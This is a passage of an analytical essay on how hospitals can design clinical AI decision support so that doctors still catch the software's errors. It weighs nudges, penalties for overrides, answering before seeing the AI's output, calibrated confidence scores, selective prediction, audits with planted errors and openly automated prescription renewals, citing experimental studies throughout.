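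The hospital could **recommend something other than what the software rates best**, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's method does when a doctor is likely to follow only half of a plan. Doctors also do this when they prescribe a forgetful patient a once-a-day pill instead of a slightly better one taken three times a day. But a good doctor would explain this if the patient asked, and he might reply that his daughter can remind him. Software that silently recommends the second-best treatment gives the doctor no such opportunity, and her patient never hears about the best one. An honest recommendation that keeps most of the benefit would be the new drug with a lower dose on the second day, with a note that the standard drug is safer if nobody will be there to lower the dose.

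Finally, the hospital could **penalise overrides**. This is the most open of the six options, since nobody deceives the doctor. If she gives in because she can't afford to lose her job, she may not be making a mistake by her own standards, so it isn't clearly wrong on either account of manipulation. It is still one of the worst options, because it gives her a reason to comply that has nothing to do with the patient and is just as strong when she has noticed a real error. A hospital can discipline a doctor who repeatedly rejects sound advice for no good reason, as it could for any other bad practice, but it should have someone review the overrides and penalise only the careless ones.

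### Five questions to ask

These arguments suggest five questions about any attempt to make doctors comply. Not everyone would accept all of them.

| Question | What fails | Who would dispute it |
|---|---|---|
| Is it truthful? | Inflated confidence, false explanations, a layout that makes unequal treatments look equal | Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results and would accept a false number if patients did better overall |
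| Is it disclosed to doctors and patients? | Hidden defaults, secret second-best advice | Noggle, for whom hidden influence need not be manipulative and open pressure can be |
| Can the doctor easily resist it? | Penalties, long forms, unobtainable permission | Anyone who thinks that the software should simply decide |
| Is it for the patient? | Sponsored alerts, targets that save an insurer money | Consequentialists, who care whether the patient benefits and not why |
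| Does it spare the doctor's ability to reject wrong advice? | Anything that reduces good and bad overrides alike | Anyone who puts accuracy first, if the doctor's overrides do more harm than good |

The question about patients needs qualifying because a hospital has more than one. Generic drugs save money that can pay for someone else's treatment, and Navathe and colleagues describe physicians as stewards of society's resources as well as advocates for their patients. A default that saves money without making the patient worse off seems fine. One that gives her a worse treatment to save money may sometimes be fair, but the hospital should defend it as rationing and not present it as her doctor's advice.

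Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, only when it violates some other right, so she would object to how these questions were derived. If she is right, the section of the argument about manipulation is unnecessary. The questions still apply, though, because patients plausibly have a right not to be misled about their treatment and doctors have a claim not to take the blame for what a hospital engineered.

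Shang and colleagues ask for a partly similar set of conditions: transparency, a real chance to opt out, influence in proportion to its purpose, and fairness between groups. Fairness deserves more attention when the nudge is towards following software. If a tool misses more cancers in one minority than in other patients, a general push to comply will harm that minority most, because their doctors' overrides were protecting them. Their list omits whether the person can still recognise and reject a bad recommendation, presumably because most people in their studies were making choices for themselves.

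The last question in the table causes the deepest disagreement because it returns to the hospital's dilemma about the doctor whose overrides do slightly more harm than good. Someone who cares only about accuracy will accept any cheap, safe way to stop her overriding the AI, but someone who wants her to be accountable will reply that the hospital should stop asking for her signature if it no longer wants her judgement.

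## Which designs leave the clinician's judgement working?

A hospital that wants to use its doctors' judgement needs a design that leads them to correct more of the software's errors without overriding more of its right answers. Researchers have proposed several such designs, but have tested most of them on laypeople or in sessions of about an hour.

### Answering before seeing the output

The simplest design hides the software's answer until the doctor has recorded her own. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, members of the public judged whether defendants were guilty, and wrong advice harmed their judgements more when they saw it before judging than afterwards. The veterinary radiologists who had to answer first also agreed with their AI tool less often.

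In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians written cases and varied when they could use a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use it from the start. The other group answered alone, then pasted their answers into the system and received its own analysis, with a summary of where it agreed and disagreed with them. They could then revise their answers.

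Physicians who used the AI first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% after. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who used the AI first scored about 9 percentage points higher.

This is weak evidence against answering first, because the AI alone scored almost 90%, so anything that brought physicians closer to its answers was likely to raise their scores. The trial included no planted errors, so it can't show which group would have resisted bad advice better.

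Answering first is also not enough by itself. The physicians who used CORA answered first and still gave up about a third of their correct answers when CORA was wrong.

Answering first also added about a minute to a ten-minute case in the trial by Everett and colleagues, although this difference could be due to chance. An extra minute for each of Dr Costa's 200 scans would total more than three hours.

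A doctor's answer can also influence the AI. Researchers had instructed one system to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't keep the two apart. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) finds that this influence can help or harm. A doctor may therefore mistake a repetition of her own opinion for a second opinion. A hospital can prevent this by withholding her answer from the software until it has produced its own.

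Having doctors answer before they see the AI's output mainly helps keep them answerable for their decisions, since a doctor who has reached her own view can give her own reasons. It also gives the hospital the data to calculate both rates of appropriate reliance.

### Making people stop and think

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that interrupts quick acceptance of a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants replaced an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to answer before seeing the suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but they didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance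 most. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, warns that forcing functions may worsen automation bias in some settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability, which may explain some of the disagreement.

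Doctors can also like a prompt that doesn't work. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, gave medical professionals a tool for questioning their first diagnosis, with no AI involved. It didn't reduce their errors, although doctors said in interviews that it made them more thoughtful. Staff surveys might therefore mislead a hospital about which prompts to keep.

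These failures may occur partly because a pause gives a doctor time but no new information. *AI Watchdog* also reports five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A forced pause may work better if the doctor has something easy to check.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

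In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which the doctor chooses a possible diagnosis and the software shows her the evidence for and against it. The software can also rule out unlikely diagnoses or suggest ones she hasn't considered, but it doesn't have to choose one. Most decision support instead recommends an answer and then gives reasons for it.

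Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version using a measure called the weight of evidence. For a finding *e* and a hypothesis *h*,

weight of evidence = ln[P(*e* | *h*) / P(*e* | not *h*)].

Suppose an irregular edge appears in 40% of cancerous thyroid nodules and 10% of harmless ones. Its weight is ln 4, or about +1.4, in favour of cancer. If a fluid-filled centre appears in 5% of cancerous nodules and 50% of harmless ones, its weight is ln 0.1, or about −2.3. If the two findings occur independently within each group, their weights add up to about −0.9, which reduces the odds of cancer to 40% of what they were. An endocrinologist who sees that the "irregular edge" is only a shadow can discard that weight and keep the rest, which she couldn't do if she were shown only a single percentage.

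In behavioural experiments by Le and colleagues, this approach made people more accurate and less reliant on the AI than a recommendation did, but they also ignored good evidence slightly more often. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions. Its participants saw evidence only when they asked for it and made little use of it, and busy doctors might not ask for it either.

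Better evidence that the wording of advice matters comes from clinicians. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. Software gave them advice that was biased against African-American and Muslim men. When it recommended calling the police, clinicians and non-clinicians alike became more likely to call them for these men. When it only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions stayed unbiased. This is strong evidence that flags protect against biased advice better than recommendations do, but flags that people can easily disregard may also help them less when the software is right.

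Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza's *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* describes a format in which the clinician acts more like a judge. In one version, a single system presents two competing diagnoses with an argument for each. In another, two systems each present an argument for a different diagnosis. The study, which was still collecting data in 2025, compares both versions with an ordinary recommendation on ten cases. It measures accuracy and uses a 22-item questionnaire on whether clinicians feel that their decisions are their own.

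That questionnaire could be misleading, because people are bad at noticing when AI has misled them. All participants also use the ordinary format first, so practice could explain part of any difference between the formats. If only one diagnosis is correct, the software has to present a persuasive case for at least one wrong diagnosis, and the clinician has only a few minutes to assess it.

In *What does it mean to provide decision support*, Richard, Mayag and colleagues (2020) want software for routine consultations to give physicians the patient data they need when they need it, and leave the diagnosis to them.

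Of these designs, showing evidence best serves the patient's values and her need for reasons. Dr Parker could show her patient the risks from the clot and the bleeding, and ask which worried the patient more. But showing evidence may make clinicians' decisions less accurate. In the sepsis experiment, physicians who saw a single recommendation did better than those who saw options to avoid.

### Matching the software's confidence to the doctor's

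Accurate confidence scores help people use an AI's advice. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to identify cities from photos with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The advice raised their accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the AI's stated confidence averaged 70%, 7.2 points when it averaged 80%, and 6.5 points when it averaged 60%.

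Calibration may still not be enough for a clinician who has her own information. Suppose software gives 200 nodules a 40% chance of cancer and another 200 a 60% chance. An endocrinologist has already examined all 400 and suspects cancer in half of each group.

| Software's score | Cancers among 100 nodules she suspects | Cancers among 100 nodules she doesn't suspect |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70 | 10 |
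| 60% | 60 | 60 |

Both scores are perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the first 200 nodules and 120 of the second 200 are cancer. But among the nodules she suspects, a higher score means a *lower* chance of cancer. If she uses the score as intended and becomes more worried as it rises, some of these decisions will get worse.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed this problem in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023). They call the software's confidence scores aligned if the chance of the outcome never falls when either the software's confidence or the person's own confidence rises. They proved that without alignment, even a rational person who trusts higher scores more may be unable to find the best way to use the scores. One solution is to calibrate the software separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the screen would show 70%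 and 60% for the nodules she suspects, and 10% and 60% for the others.

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2025), 703 people played an online card game with AI assistance. They made better decisions when the AI's confidence was better aligned with their own, and recalibrating the AI to increase that alignment improved their decisions.

The method changes the displayed number, as Vodrahalli and colleagues' did, but it doesn't deceive the doctor, because the new number is a better estimate based on both her assessment and the software's output. Its main purpose is accuracy. To use it, a hospital would need each doctor to record her confidence before seeing the score, and would need the true diagnoses for many of her past cases. It would also have to repeat the work as her skills changed. That may be realistic for thyroid scans but not for a rare disease.

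### Software that stays silent when it is unsure

Software could also withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this on 259 clinicians deciding how to treat patients with breathing failure. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, so the software could answer for one condition and withhold its answer for another.

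For conditions where the software was likely to mislead them, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its wrong predictions. When the screen showed "the model defers to you" instead, they recovered part of the lost accuracy. But they were also significantly more likely than without AI to leave a condition the patient had untreated, especially if they had never used AI in their work.

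When the software showed nothing for a condition, the clinicians may have assumed that the patient didn't have it. They had all ticked a box to confirm they understood that this assumption was wrong, so a warning in the manual probably won't solve the problem. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreating breathing failure may do more harm than overtreating it.

The experiment also used an unrealistically good filter. The researchers knew the true diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. Real software has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, and it will sometimes assign high confidence to a wrong one. Language models may be particularly bad at making that estimate. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites research in which medical models often answered even when they had an explicit option not to.

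*Decide, Ask, or Defer* also distinguishes handing a case to a clinician from asking for more information about the patient. A request for a missing blood test may be safer than a blank space, because the doctor knows what to do next and is less likely to mistake the request for reassurance.

Having the AI withhold its answer in some cases helps safety. It also helps keep the doctor answerable in those cases, because she has to reach her own decision. But it does not make her check the answers she does see.

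### Do nudges towards critical thinking steer doctors too?

Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022), in *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, want designers to nudge clinicians towards more critical use of AI. For example, if software estimates a patient's chance of surviving a year after a procedure, the screen could prompt the physician to record which other factors or expert opinions she consulted to corroborate or challenge the estimate. The patient's version could prompt him to circle the treatment goals that matter to him.

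These nudges also steer people. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke acknowledge the objection that nudging can be manipulation, and the problem of who decides what counts as a good decision. They want several groups, not just the developers, to have a say in this.

A nudge that asks the doctor what else she considered deserves more leniency than a pre-filled biopsy order, because it doesn't favour one answer and works by getting her to attend to the patient. The hospital can also tell her why the question is there without spoiling its effect. This matters because a nudge that works only while she doesn't understand it probably isn't helping her think.

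A prompt meant to make a doctor reflect can easily bias her decision instead. If a form asks for reasons only when she accepts the software's answer, it will push her towards overriding, just as a form required only for overrides pushes her towards accepting. If the software is right 99% of the time, most of the extra overrides would be mistakes. The prompt should therefore appear whichever way she decides, or for a random sample of cases. The hospital should also test whether the prompt helps her tell right outputs from wrong ones.

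Even a fair prompt takes time away from other patients. A doctor who sees the same checklist 200 times a day will learn to fill it in without reading it.

### Time, planted errors and records

None of these designs works if the doctor has no time to use it. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025), the white paper of the British Shared CAIRE project, recommends protected time for clinicians to learn their AI tools. It also recommends that AI companies train clinicians in the tools' limits and that hospitals state that clinicians are not expected to defer to the tools. Dr Costa would also need protected time to review scans, which means a shorter list or more colleagues.

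In the project, 21 clinicians held mock consultations with actors, using different kinds of simulated AI. The decisions were whether to start a patient on insulin and whether to recommend a caesarean section. Clinicians generally preferred the version that gave relevant information, such as risk figures, without a recommendation. When the tool advised a vaginal birth against clinical guidance, one clinician said it "made me second guess myself quite a lot".

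The white paper therefore recommends tools that only provide information, at least until product liability law changes so that clinicians don't take all the blame. It warns that a hospital can turn an information tool into a recommendation by linking its output to a protocol that requires a specific treatment. The advice is sensible for specialists, but the study mainly measured preferences and experiences, and it was funded by a charity connected with Medical Protection, the doctors' defence body.

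Two other recommendations are more doubtful. The paper says clinicians should use AI only within their existing expertise, which would rule out the thyroid tool for the primary care clinicians who may benefit from it most. It also leaves clinicians some discretion over whether to tell patients about the AI, although it recommends disclosure in certain critical cases. That discretion is hard to accept if the hospital has also told patients that a doctor decides.

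A hospital can check whether its doctors are catching the AI's errors by planting some. Airports do this by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff inspect. A hospital could mix old scans with known diagnoses into a doctor's list, attach wrong AI outputs to some of them, and block any resulting orders. If it planted one error a day, a doctor who normally catches 40% of errors would have about a 1 in 27,000 chance of missing all 20 in a working month. Reviewing those 20 scans would take the doctor an hour, at three minutes each.

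The hospital should tell doctors that the audit exists, but not which scans belong to it. The audit also has to include outputs the hospital knows are right, because a doctor could catch every planted error by rejecting every output. Planted errors might keep doctors alert when real ones are rare, but they might also make doctors too suspicious. The method needs a trial before hospitals rely on it.

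Hospitals can use records of overrides to check the software as well as the doctors. If several doctors start rejecting outputs from one scanner, the scanner or the software may be faulty. The hospital should also review a sample of the outputs that doctors accepted, because override records won't reveal errors that everyone missed. It should compare the results for different groups of patients.

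### Automating openly

If careful audits show that a doctor's review adds nothing, the hospital could stop asking for it. It would tell patients that software makes the decision, remove the doctor's signature, and accept responsibility for the results. IDx-DR is a precedent. The FDA authorised it in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images, and its maker took out malpractice insurance for it.

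Doctronic's AI prescription renewals in Utah are a current test case. Politico reported in January 2026 that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the AI would handle renewals alone, and that the company had insurance covering the AI's decisions. Seven months after launch, physicians were still reviewing renewals.

The case for letting the AI proceed is fairly strong. Most prescription renewals are routine, and a patient who waits for one may miss doses. Doctors could spend the time on people who need an examination. An insured company is also better able to compensate a harmed patient than a physician who approved hundreds of renewals in an afternoon.

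The case against dropping physician review starts with the company's own figures, in which physicians disagreed with 9% of the renewals the AI recommended. Nobody can say that review adds nothing until someone has checked how often those physicians were right. A renewal also gives a doctor a chance to notice that a drug no longer suits a patient, perhaps because her kidneys are failing. And a company that earns money from renewals has a reason to approve them.

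Openness matters as much as accuracy. Utah's acne pilot isn't open enough, because even prescriptions that nobody reviews will carry a clinician's name, which leaves the clinician to take the blame. An institution that takes responsibility must name someone who can investigate complaints and switch the system off. It must compensate patients without making them prove that a doctor was careless, and let them ask for a human decision. In Europe, it may also need patients' explicit consent or a law that permits the arrangement.

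Open automation doesn't satisfy every reason for involving a human, because nobody examines the patient or asks what she wants from treatment. This makes it easier to defend for reading an image than for choosing between chemotherapy and palliative care.

Letting software openly handle the clearest cases could also give doctors time to judge the others properly. If Dr Costa reads scans for six hours a day, she has less than two minutes for each of the 200. If the software handled the 120 clearest cysts, she would have four and a half minutes for each of the other 80. Suppose it missed one cancer in every 1,000 scans it handled alone. Over 250 working days, that would be 30 missed cancers, and the hospital would have to explain them to the patients itself. If Dr Costa had reviewed those scans in four seconds each, she would probably have missed most of the same cancers, but the hospital could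 have blamed her.
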